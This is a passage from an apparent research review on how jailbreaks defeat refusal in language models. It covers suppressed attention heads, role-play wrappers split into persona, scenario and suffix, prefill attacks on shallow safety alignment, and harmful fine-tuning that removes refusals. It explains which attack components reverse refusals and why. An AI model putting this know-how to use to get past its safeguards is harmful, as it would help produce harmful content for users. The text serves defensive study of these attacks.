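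The coupling penalties account for part of the improvement. Over three of the attacks, training without them left average scores of 0.233 for Llama and 0.400 for Qwen, compared with 0.120 and 0.173 for the full method. The claim that training needs to cover both the prompt and the response has less support. For Llama, covering either one alone worked about as well against attacks as covering both, and for Qwen, covering only the prompt worked slightly better. Covering only the response gave Llama its best result against the code attack, which fits the finding that some harm signal appears only in the response. But Qwen did better against that attack when training covered only the prompt. The clearest benefit of covering both was that Qwen refused fewer harmless requests.

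HARC also worked on larger models. The average fell from 0.618 to 0.064 for Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 for Qwen2.5-72B. Code was again the most effective attack. However, someone with access to a model's weights could undo the protection by training the model on about 160 harmful examples. The researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat HARC.

### Attention heads that attacks suppress

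An attack may remove some of a model's internal signals but not others. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for such differences among attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that bring in information from other tokens. In Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, they measured how much each head in the early and middle layers contributed to the refusal direction at the end of the instruction.

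They first kept the heads whose contributions clearly differed between plain harmful and harmless prompts, with the two distributions overlapping by less than half. They then used the same threshold to check whether an attack changed each head's contribution.

| Effect of the attack on the head | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Little change | 80 | 43 |
| Contribution to refusal falls | 21 | 20 |
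| Contribution to refusal rises | 17 | 19 |

Most of the heads that distinguished harmful prompts in Llama-3 responded much the same way under attack. The attacks suppressed heads mainly in the first four layers and strengthened heads mainly in the middle layers.

To test whether the suppressed heads matter, the researchers pushed those heads' outputs away from refusal while the models processed plain harmful prompts. Changing eight heads raised the share of harmful responses from about zero to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Changing around 20 randomly chosen heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing a few specific heads is therefore enough to make these models comply with most plain harmful prompts, though real attacks may also work in other ways.

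The evidence that the models still recognize harm under attack is weaker. In the middle layers, average activation under attack was 72% of its level for plain harmful prompts in Llama-3 and 56% in Llama-2. But this average ignores sign, so a strong push away from refusal counts the same as a strong push towards it. Disabling the strengthened heads reduced the average by only 14% and 18%, so most of the activation came from elsewhere.

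The strengthened heads may also be responding to the attack itself, by detecting text that looks like a jailbreak. Yin and colleagues separated the effect of the original request's words from that of the text added by the attack. The suppressed and strengthened heads reacted similarly to the request, but the added text lowered the suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the strengthened heads by about the same amount. Adding the same attack text to a harmless request would help test this explanation.

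### How filtering the pairs limits the conclusions

Yin and colleagues kept only refusal reversals, the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but the attacked version succeeded. About 10,000 attacked prompts yielded 378 such pairs for Llama-2 (roughly 3.8%) and 176 for Llama-3 (roughly 1.8%).

This filter suits a study of how reversals happen. Without it, the attacked group would include many prompts the model still refused, and their strong refusal signals could hide the effect of a successful attack.

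The filter also removed about 96% of the attacked prompts for Llama-2 and 98% for Llama-3, so the results describe a small and unusual group and do not show what attacks usually do to these models. Most of the removed prompts probably failed to get a harmful answer, and they would make a useful comparison. If failed attacks suppress the same heads just as strongly, something else must determine whether an attack succeeds. The intervention shows that strong enough suppression can cause a harmful response, but not that suppression differs between successful and failed attacks.

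Pooling different attacks can also make the average misleading. The study combined optimised suffixes, automatically generated jailbreaks, prompts containing many examples, and rewritten requests. If half of the successful prompts kept the full harm signal and the other half lost it completely, the average would be half the normal signal, a value that none of the prompts had. If one attack succeeds much more often than the others, the average will mostly reflect that attack. The two models also have different sets of pairs, so differences between the models may come from the prompts.

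Chua and colleagues also selected successful attacks, but they reported each attack separately. Their study can therefore show that harm recognition varies between attacks, though not how common each pattern is among all attempts.

### Separating harm perception from refusal within a layer

Yin and colleagues examined only attention heads, which are half of what happens in a layer. After attention has brought in information from other tokens, a feed-forward network transforms each token's state separately. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured what each part adds to the hidden state. (MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is another name for the feed-forward network.)

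They used a probe to measure how well each part's output distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. To measure refusal, they converted the hidden state into scores for possible next words, then compared the scores of words typical of refusals with those of words typical of compliance. They say a part of the layer "writes" refusal if it shifts this comparison towards refusal.

The study compared 18 pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their instruction-trained versions. In all 36 models, harmfulness was easier to read from attention than from feed-forward networks, especially in early layers. In all 18 instruction-trained models, feed-forward networks wrote more refusal than attention did. Instruction training increased this writing in every pair but didn't consistently make harmfulness easier to read, so it seems to have taught the models mainly to act on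 information already present in them.

The researchers then tested the connection between attention and the feed-forward networks. They replaced some of the attention outputs for a harmless prompt with those from a matched harmful one. In Qwen3-8B, this raised refusals from 11 to 39 out of 100 harmless prompts. When they also restored the original outputs of later feed-forward networks, refusals fell to 14. In Gemma 4 12B, refusals rose from 14 to 58, then fell to 16. So much of attention's effect on refusal passed through the feed-forward networks in these two models. But the same changes had almost no effect on Qwen3.5-9B, so this pathway may not explain refusal in every model.

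Weng and colleagues also gave each prompt a perception score from attention and a decision score from the feed-forward networks. They compared four attacks in three models. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it inside another task, had the lowest perception scores, fairly low decision scores and the highest success rate. AutoDAN, which generates fluent jailbreak text, and PAIR had higher perception scores than ReNeLLM, but their decision scores were still low. Prompts with optimised suffixes had decision scores close to those of plain harmful prompts, and fewer of these attacks succeeded.

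The researchers also used the two scores to decide whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both before the model answered. They tested this on successful jailbreaks, wrongly refused harmless requests and ordinary harmless requests. The average error rate was 38.1% using the perception score alone, 35.0% using the decision score alone and 30.3% using both, so each score contains some information that the other lacks.

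### How refusal develops across the prompt

Both scores come from the end of the prompt, but a refusal may begin to form much earlier. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) located these earlier stages using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differed only in a key word. They copied the hidden states at one position from the harmful prompt into the harmless one and checked whether the model then refused.

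Copying the states at the harmful word often caused a refusal, as expected. In the middle layers, copying the states at the next token also had a strong effect, even when that token was only a question mark. At later tokens, the effect moved to deeper layers and generally weakened, though it partly recovered at the last token. In Llama-3.2-3B, copying the states from three layers at the token after the harmful word caused refusals in over 60% of cases at best, compared with about 30% at the last token.

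These experiments used only plain prompts. Hu and colleagues argue that the early signal survives many attacks because a token's hidden state depends only on that token and those before it. A suffix therefore cannot change the hidden states of the request it follows. This reasoning does not apply to a wrapper placed before the request or to an attack that rewords it.

The researchers looked for the early signal under attack by training a detector on hidden states from the middle layers at every token of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. At that threshold, it detected between 85.4% and 96.5% of suffix attacks in three models and at least 98.8% of AutoDAN prompts.

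These rates include attacks that failed. Llama-3.1-8B resisted 88.3% of the suffix attacks without any detector, and the detector missed 14.6% of all the suffix attacks, so it could in principle have missed every one of the 11.7% that succeeded. The AutoDAN result for Mistral 7B is much stronger evidence. There, 96.8% of the attacks succeeded and the detector missed only 1.2% of the prompts, so it must have detected nearly all the successful ones. Even so, the detector may have learned to recognise harmful topics or words instead of the refusal process that the researchers traced.

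Hu and colleagues also tried a simpler detector that used one direction at the last token. It caught less than 1% of suffix attacks in Llama and none in Qwen, which suggests these attacks suppress the final signal. But with the same threshold it also missed 87% of plain harmful prompts in Llama and half in Qwen, so the attacks explain only part of the failure.

Attackers who know about a detector can try to evade it. Researchers have defeated and then rebuilt detectors that read a model's internal states, as Derya and Sunar did in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026).

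### Where the studies agree and conflict

The four studies measured different things, often in different places, so their signals are not interchangeable.

| Study | Models used for the main measurements | Where it measured | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | End of the instruction, end of the prompt, start of the response | Separate harmfulness and refusal directions |
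| Yin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B | End of the instruction | Each attention head's contribution to the refusal direction |
| Weng and colleagues | 18 pairs of models, with attacks compared in three models | Mainly just before the answer | Harm information in attention and refusal writing in feed-forward networks |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B | Every token and layer | Whether copied hidden states cause refusal |

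The studies agree that a model can give a harmful answer while retaining some internal information about harm or refusal. They also suggest that refusal involves several steps, so an attack can succeed without removing all of the model's information about harm. Together, the results of Yin and Weng suggest that suppressing a few early attention heads could deprive later feed-forward networks of the information they need to produce a refusal, although neither study traced that whole path under attack.

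The following table classifies attacks by which signal they weaken, using the two studies that measured harm and refusal separately.

| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Low | Chua and colleagues, Llama |
| Request as code | Close to harmless prompts | Close to harmless prompts | Chua and colleagues, both models |
| Nested rewriting (ReNeLLM) | Lowest of four attacks | Fairly low | Weng and colleagues |
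| Iterative rewriting (PAIR) | Below harmless prompts | Active | Chua and colleagues, Llama |
| Iterative rewriting (PAIR) | Partly preserved | Weak | Weng and colleagues |

The results for PAIR conflict on both signals. One possible reason is that Chua and colleagues measured only successful prompts, while Weng and colleagues seem to have averaged over all attempts. Failed attempts might raise the average harm signal, but they should also raise the refusal signal, so they cannot explain why the refusal signal was weaker in Weng's study. The studies also measured refusal differently, which could explain that part of the conflict, because a state might lie along the refusal direction at one layer without the feed-forward networks making refusal words more likely. PAIR also writes new prompts for each model and request, so the two studies may have tested quite different rewordings.

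Studies of optimised suffixes also disagree, but their disagreement is easier to explain. Arditi and colleagues found that one suffix reduced the refusal signal to about the level of harmless prompts, whereas Weng and colleagues found that the model still wrote the refusal signal at close to normal strength. Suffixes succeeded less often in Weng's tests, so Weng's average probably includes many prompts that the model still refused.

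Internal measurements also depend on when they are taken. Weng and colleagues studied six models that can reason before answering. Harm could be read from the models' internal states throughout the reasoning, but a strong internal refusal signal appeared only just before the answer began. A researcher who measured refusal halfway through the reasoning could wrongly conclude that the model would not refuse.

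### When a weaker harm signal may be correct

The main objection to these comparisons is that rewriting a request can make it milder or more ambiguous, in which case the model is right to represent it as less harmful.

This objection is most serious for PAIR. Chua and colleagues suggest that its rewritten prompts score below ordinary harmless ones because they resemble educational or safety-related questions. Some may be such questions. Before HARC training, Llama's responses under PAIR averaged 0.470, or 2.9 on the original five-point scale. A score of 3 means the response engages with the topic without fully serving the harmful aim. The average could come from a mixture of refusals and fully harmful answers, or from many partial answers to milder questions.

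The strong harm signal during responses to PAIR suggests that at least some of the answers were harmful. But a harmful answer does not prove that the prompt clearly asked for one. The model may have gone further than an ambiguous question required. That would still be a safety failure, but a different one from failing to recognize an obviously harmful request.

Hu and colleagues found direct evidence that an attack can destroy a request's meaning. They optimised suffixes to elicit harmful answers and evade their detector. The detector still caught 84.3% of the prompts, and many that evaded it no longer worked as harmful requests. In one case, the model responded to a request about manipulating financial markets as if it were a confused question about a programming tool, so the prompt's low harm score was reasonable.

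The objection is much weaker for persona attacks, because the wrapper can contain the original request word for word. Chua and colleagues also found a high harm signal in Llama for these attacks. Code attacks fall in between, because they can preserve the full harmful aim while changing its form completely. A model that gives a relevant harmful answer to a code attack must have understood much of the request. Such a model's weak harm signal is therefore better evidence of a recognition failure, though the unusual format may also have affected the measurement.

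Researchers could address the objection by asking people to rate how harmful each rewritten request is without showing them the original. If people rate the two versions as equally harmful but the model's harm signal falls, the model has probably missed some of the harm in the rewritten one. If the ratings fall along with the signal, the weaker signal is probably correct.

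## Controlled experiments with benign counterparts and separated wrapper parts

A wrapper may affect how a model responds to any request inside it, harmful or not, even if it leaves the request unchanged. Researchers can measure this general effect by putting a benign counterpart of the harmful request in the same wrapper. They can also remove parts of the wrapper to see which ones reverse refusals.

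### The two-by-two design

The design presents harmful and benign requests both plain and wrapped, which gives four kinds of prompt. A harmful request and its benign counterpart should go into exactly the same wrapper, so that only the request differs. In some of the training data for *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the two wrappers are identical byte for byte.

Let H be the refusal rate for harmful requests and B the rate for benign ones. The wrapper's effect on refusals of harm, beyond its effect on refusals in general, is

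difference in differences = (H wrapped − H plain) − (B wrapped − B plain).

Rearranging the terms gives (H wrapped − B wrapped) − (H plain − B plain). This is the change in the harm gap, which is how much more often the model refuses harmful requests than benign ones.

The following invented figures are for three models that would look identical if researchers tested only harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, wrapped | Benign, plain | Benign, wrapped | Difference in differences |
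|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 90% | 60% | 5% | 5% | −30 points |
| B | 90% | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0 points |
| C | 90% | 60% | 5% | 55% | −80 points |

In model A, the wrapper reduces only refusals of harmful requests. Model B refuses both harmful and benign requests less often, but its harm gap is still 55 points. Model C refuses wrapped harmful and benign requests almost equally often, so most of its remaining refusals are probably reactions to the wrapper. Its 30-point drop in refusals of harmful requests greatly understates how much the wrapper affected its ability to tell the two kinds apart.

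Real results like model B's are hard to find, because most models refuse few plain benign requests. In Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play study, one wrapper lowered Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 87.9% to 0.8% on harmful requests and from 1.9% to zero on benign ones. The difference in differences is −85.2 points, but the benign rate could not have fallen by more than 1.9 points. To test whether a wrapper weakens refusal in general, researchers would need benign requests that the model often refuses without the wrapper.

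The same kind of crossed design can separate harm from other features. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* crossed real harm with alarming vocabulary and found that harm had the larger effect on refusal (regression coefficients of 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for vocabulary).

### What wrapped benign prompts reveal

Wrapped benign prompts are often missing from evaluations, because studies of attacks usually wrap only harmful requests and tests of over-refusal usually present harmless requests in plain form. They have been used for longer in training data. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) included them in the WildJailbreak dataset so that models would not learn to refuse everything that looks like a jailbreak.

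A detector can make the same mistake. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained a probe to detect harmful prompts from the internal states of Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model that does not use attention. The probe initially flagged 78% of benign prompts in a jailbreak wrapper, so it was partly detecting the wrapper. After they added such prompts to its training data, it flagged none of them. It still flagged all 100 harmful prompts in a test where the attacker optimised each prompt against the defence.

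Without wrapped benign prompts, the original fault would have been easy to miss, because a detector that flags every wrapped prompt also catches every wrapped attack. The remedy does not always work. Bosco and Srinivasan found that, in a model that combines attention with another mechanism, it corrected a detector at one internal location but not at another.

Models, too, can react to the form of an attack. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on matching themes. They replaced letters in the requests with lookalike characters, then put the encoded text in a template with a notice of the encoding and an instruction to work with it.

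| Model | Harmful, plain | Benign, plain | Harmful, encoded | Benign, encoded | Change in harm gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% | −82 points |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% | −34 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% | −20 points |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% | −9 points |

Llama refused exactly as many encoded benign requests as encoded harmful ones, so its refusals no longer depended on harm. Its negative resilience gap makes it look robust only because it refused more harmful requests when they were encoded. Qwen refused slightly fewer encoded harmful requests than Llama did but still answered most encoded benign ones. Mistral's change is small enough to be due to chance.

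To separate the effect of the template from that of the encoding, Zhang and colleagues also put unencoded requests in the template. The template caused the loss in two of the models, and the changed characters caused it in a third. The choice of encoding matters too. With a different set of substitute characters, Llama kept a gap of 18 points, refusing 59% of harmful requests and 41% of benign ones.

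Testing only harmful requests can also hide an improvement. Tülu's refusal rate for encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94% between the first and last stages of its safety and instruction training, a change small enough to be chance. The harm gap for encoded requests grew from 20 to 46 points over the same stages, because the model refused far fewer benign ones.

### How role-play affects refusal

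Chowdhury and colleagues applied the two-by-two design to role-play and also divided each wrapper into parts. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B on 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. They wrote by hand a benign counterpart for each request. Their four wrappers framed the request as part of academic threat analysis, military intelligence work, a security exercise or a historical case study.

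Depending on the model and the collection, refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% on plain prompts to 0–10.4% on wrapped ones, averaged over the wrappers. Qwen3 refused no harmful request in any wrapper. The historical wrapper was the least effective, and Llama still refused 21.0% of the HarmBench requests that used it.

The lower end of the plain range is probably too low. It comes from Gemma, which refused 52.7% of plain AdvBench requests according to a program that matches typical refusal phrases. In a separate run on about half of these requests, a language model judged the meaning of each response and found that Gemma refused 98.8%. The choice of requests cannot plausibly explain such a large difference, so the program must have missed many refusals, and the wrappers probably reversed more refusals than the main results suggest.

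The comparison for the other three models also had a flaw. Their plain prompts came with a one-sentence system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, and their wrapped prompts did not, so the drop in refusals could have come partly from removing that message. The separate run treated the system message the same way in every condition, and the average refusal rate across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%, so removing the message cannot explain most of the drop.

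Most of the lost refusals became harmful answers. In the separate run, the share of responses giving concrete help towards a harmful aim rose from at most 4.5% to at least 85.9% on AdvBench in all four models. On HarmBench, it rose from 14.5–35.4% to 67.9–86.0%.

### How the parts of a wrapper combine

Each wrapper has three parts. The *persona* assigns the model a role and a job, the *scenario* introduces the request as part of a situation, and the *suffix* follows the request and gives the task, rules and output instructions. Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations of these parts while keeping the request and the remaining text unchanged. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5.

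| Parts present | Harmful help | Refusal | Other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

No part has a large effect alone. The scenario raises the rate of harmful help by 5.4 points and the suffix raises it by 12.5, but together they raise it by 51.9. Someone who tested each part separately would badly underestimate the complete wrapper's effect.

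Across all four models, adding the scenario when the suffix was already present raised harmful help by 38.4 points. Adding the suffix to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points, and adding the persona to both raised it by 12.4. These figures are the effects of single additions. The interaction between scenario and suffix is itself a difference in differences:

(scenario and suffix − suffix alone) − (scenario alone − neither) = 35.0 points.

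The scenario added 35.0 points more when the suffix was present than when it was absent. With the persona present, the scenario added 9.2 points less with the suffix than without it. This may be because the persona plus either other part already produces harmful help about half the time, which leaves less for the third part to add.

The measured effect of a wrapper part depends on which other parts are present. In the three-model averages, the persona adds 3.7 points to a plain request, 31.2 to a scenario and 14.4 to a scenario with a suffix. Researchers who only removed the persona from the complete wrapper would see only the 14.4-point effect.

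Counting only refusals would hide some differences. The models refused about as often with a persona and scenario as with a scenario and suffix, but they gave harmful help 15 percentage points more often with the scenario and suffix.

The labels are a weakness in these results because language models judged the responses without a representative human check and marked about 16% of their judgements as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated a worst case in which every uncertain or "other" label could be wrong in the direction that most reduced each effect. Adding the scenario to the suffix would still contribute at least 9.9 points, and adding the suffix to the scenario at least 17.9, but the persona's effect and both interactions could change sign. The errors are unlikely to all fall in the least favourable direction, but the evidence for the two large additions is clearly stronger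 than the evidence for the persona's effect or the interactions.

### The harm signal at the request and before the answer

Benign counterparts also improve measurements of a model's internal states. If researchers measure only harmful prompts, a signal could change under attack simply because of the added text. Chowdhury and colleagues subtracted the average state for wrapped benign prompts from the average for wrapped harmful ones, which removes anything the wrapper adds equally to both.

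They compared this wrapped contrast, w, with the contrast between plain harmful and plain benign prompts, p:

score = (w·p)/(p·p).

A score of 1 means the wrapped contrast w is as strong as the plain contrast p in p's direction, and 0 means w has no component in that direction. For example, if p is (3, 4) and w is (2, 1), the score is (6 + 4)/25 = 0.4.

*Harmfulness retention* is the score at the tokens of the request, and *refusal transfer* is the score at the template tokens that introduce the response. The researchers calculated both scores separately for requests that the model stopped refusing when the wrapper was added and requests that it still refused. The table gives averages over the last quarter of the layers for AdvBench requests.

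| Model | Retention, refusal reversed | Retention, refusal kept | Transfer, refusal reversed | Transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Harmfulness retention is high whether or not the refusal survives. Refusal transfer is low in both groups, but two to three times as high when the model still refuses. The pattern is the same on HarmBench. This supports the explanation that the models recognised the harm but did not act on it, and agrees with the result for persona attacks on Llama in *HARC*. Qwen3 had similar scores for reversed refusals, with harmfulness retention of 0.76 and refusal transfer of 0.07, but it had no surviving refusals for comparison.

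The high retention scores are partly expected, because the suffix comes after the request and cannot affect the model's states there. Only the persona and the opening of the scenario could have lowered the scores. The difference in refusal transfer is also partly expected. A model about to refuse the harmful prompt and answer the benign one should be in quite different states for the two prompts, while a model about to answer both may be in similar states. Refusal transfer may therefore reflect the model's decision without showing what caused it.

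Some groups of surviving refusals were tiny. For instance, only 4 of Llama's 457 AdvBench refusals survived the academic wrapper. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the comparison using the same plain contrast for both groups and excluding wrappers with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 surviving refusals. Refusal transfer was still higher for surviving refusals in every model, on both collections and at all three thresholds.

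The inconsistent system message is a bigger problem here than for the refusal rates, because the researchers did not repeat these measurements with the message held constant. Gemma had no system message in either condition and shows the same pattern, which suggests that the message is not the main cause, though results from one model are not enough to establish this for the others.

Both scores also depend on the benign counterparts, which no one has independently validated. The researchers found one AdvBench counterpart that was still harmful and another that was malformed. Excluding these two changed each later intervention result by at most 0.81 points, but the researchers did not recalculate the internal scores, and the other counterparts could have similar faults.

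Another reason for caution is that wrapped benign prompts did not give a clean baseline of ordinary, helpful answers. With the security exercise's scenario and suffix, Llama refused only 0.4% of benign AdvBench counterparts, but the judge found only 14.3% of the responses useful and 57.4% incoherent, repetitive or irrelevant. It also labelled 31.4% as harmful help. Llama may have produced harmful content that the user had not requested, or the judge may have mislabelled ambiguous text about security.

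### Restoring refusal and the cost to benign requests

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the state just before the answer affects refusal by changing that state while keeping the prompt the same. They added the difference between the plain and wrapped contrasts, p − w, to the model's states at the start of the response. At the best settings, Llama then refused every AdvBench request that it had refused in plain form but answered when wrapped. They also removed the plain contrast from the model's states on plain harmful prompts, which stopped up to 96.8% of refusals.

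These results are best cases because the researchers calculated the changes from the same requests they tested and chose the best result across many layers and strengths. Even so, the method did not always work. In Qwen3, it raised refusals by 99.2 points in the security exercise but by only 0.2 points in the military wrapper.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers chose the changes using one set of requests and tested them on another. They calculated how a model's average state differed with and without one part of the wrapper, then shifted the states towards the average without it. The table shows the results of reversing the scenario's effect this way, with the suffix present and the persona absent. The last column applies the difference-in-differences formula to the intervention. A positive number means the intervention widened the harm gap.

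| Model | Change in harmful help | Change in harmful refusals | Change in benign refusals | Difference in differences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | +33.5 | +25.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | +87.4 | −12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | +13.9 | +22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | +0.3 | +13.6 |

Help with harmful requests fell most for Gemma, but mainly because it then refused almost everything, including 88.6% of benign requests. Its harm gap shrank, partly because benign refusals started lower and could rise further. The intervention therefore made Gemma refuse more readily without restoring its ability to refuse selectively.

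Llama's averages combine two very different results. Changing one layer raised refusals of harmful prompts by about 29 to 34 points and refusals of benign prompts by about 1 point or less. Changing the next layer raised refusals of harmful prompts by 78 to 97 points, but also raised refusals of benign prompts by 66 to 67 points.

Extra refusals did not always make responses to benign requests less useful. With the military wrapper on Gemma, one change raised benign refusals from 1.6% to 100% but also raised the share of useful responses from 9.3% to 43.4%. Most responses before the change were incoherent or irrelevant, and many of the refusals after it offered a safe alternative.

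More targeted changes in Llama were more selective. The researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one layer with those the heads produced for the same request without the scenario. This reduced harmful help by 56.2 points and raised benign refusals by only 0.4 points. The small rise in refusals is weaker evidence that the model remained helpful, because few of its responses to these benign prompts were useful before the change.

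At least 230 of the 258 test requests had appeared in earlier analyses that could have influenced where the researchers looked. The results show that the effects persist on a different set of requests, but they may overstate the size of the effects on completely unseen ones.

### Influence without a complete pathway

These interventions are good evidence that a model's state just before the answer helps determine whether it refuses. They do not establish how information about harm reaches that point, or whether the wrapper works by lowering refusal transfer.

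Chowdhury and colleagues used 32 requests to test one pathway through which the suffix might act in Llama. Replacing a feed-forward network's output with its output from the prompt without the suffix reduced harmful help by 40.6 points. Doing the same for three attention heads two layers later reduced it by 34.4 points, and changing both reduced it by 53.1 points. If the feed-forward network acted through those heads, returning the heads to their original outputs should have weakened its effect. The effect stayed at 40.6 points, so the experiment did not support this pathway.

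The role of the scenario heads is also unclear. The researchers suspected that the heads distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. Transferring the heads' outputs from prompts that asked for the activity to prompts that asked for analysis reduced harmful help by 43.8 to 59.4 points. But transfers between differently worded analysis prompts also changed harmful help, by as much as 25 points. The heads therefore respond to wording as well as, or perhaps instead of, the proposed distinction.

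### Larger models and other role-play prompts

The four main models are small and open, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In a further test on Llama-3.1-70B, the security exercise wrapper raised the rate of harmful help from 2.5% to 34.2%, and the model still refused 64.8% of the requests. The wrapper was much less effective than on the smaller Llama, but the internal pattern was similar. For requests that changed from refusal to harmful help, harmfulness retention was 0.74 and refusal transfer was 0.07, compared with a refusal transfer of 0.17 for requests the model still refused.

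Letting Qwen3 reason before answering gave little protection. It still provided harmful help for 91.1% of wrapped AdvBench requests and 87.9% of wrapped HarmBench requests.

The pattern also appeared with automatically generated role-play prompts. With three attempts per request, these prompts turned a refusal into harmful help for 46% to 62% of 50 requests, depending on the model. For the successful prompts, harmfulness retention was 0.88 to 0.94 and refusal transfer was 0.05 to 0.09. The pattern is therefore not limited to the four handwritten wrappers, but no one has tested it in this way on the much larger closed models that most people use.

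## Experiments and theory on the first output tokens

The role-play wrappers that Chowdhury and colleagues tested weakened refusal before the model began its response. Other attacks leave the prompt unchanged and interfere with the response. The simplest is a prefill, which is text that an attacker places at the start of the response for the model to continue. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, and by 2024 Anthropic also let developers prefill Claude's responses to steer the model.

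### Shallow safety alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *shallow safety alignment* for safety training that changes a model's output probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of the response, enough to start a refusal. A model with deep alignment could still refuse after it had begun a harmful answer.

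To measure this, the researchers compared chat models with their base models, the versions that developers have pretrained but not yet given any safety training. They gave both versions a harmful request and the first part of a harmful answer, then compared their probabilities for the next token. The usual measure of such a difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(v) ln[p(v)/q(v)].

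Here p(v) is the aligned model's probability for token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum covers every possible next token. The result is 0 if the two models give every token the same probability.

Suppose only two next tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that continues towards an answer. The following figures are invented.

| Position in the response | Aligned model: refuse / answer | Base model: refuse / answer | KL divergence |
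|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 1.34 |
| 20 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.02 |

The first value is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.80) = 1.34. Safety training has greatly changed how this model predicts its first token, but after 19 tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model predicts the twentieth almost exactly as the base model would.

Qi and colleagues found that the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones in both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They used 330 harmful requests, with answers written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

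### Supplying the opening words

Llama 2 7B Chat opened its responses to 96.1% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma 7B opened 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues started the base models' responses with openings like these and let the models continue. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
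|---|---:|---:|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the most effective refusal opening, the base models looked almost as safe as the chat models. They were only continuing an apology, without having gained any refusal knowledge, and would probably have declined many harmless requests too. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making a refusal opening likely, because ordinary text continuation then produces the rest of the refusal.

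Standard training methods do little to discourage this. People who write example responses have no reason to write one that starts helping with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, if a model nearly always opens with a refusal, there are almost no chances to penalize what it would write after a harmful opening.

Supplying a harmful opening has the opposite effect. When Llama 2 7B Chat had to continue from the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of its responses were harmful, compared with almost none normally. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%, so most of the increase came from the first 5 tokens.

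Qi and colleagues argue that shallow alignment also helps explain other attacks. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing to the request. Repeated sampling at unusual settings sometimes produces a response that doesn't open with a refusal. In both cases, little prevents the model from continuing with harmful content after that opening.

Further training can also remove refusals quickly. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six. The first few tokens produced the largest training signals, and the model's probabilities changed most at those positions.

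### Teaching recovery and protecting the opening

Qi and colleagues tested two remedies. One trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama 2 7B Chat to produce the refusal. Half the time the refusal came directly after the request, and otherwise it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also trained it to reproduce its original responses to ordinary requests.

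| Attack | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
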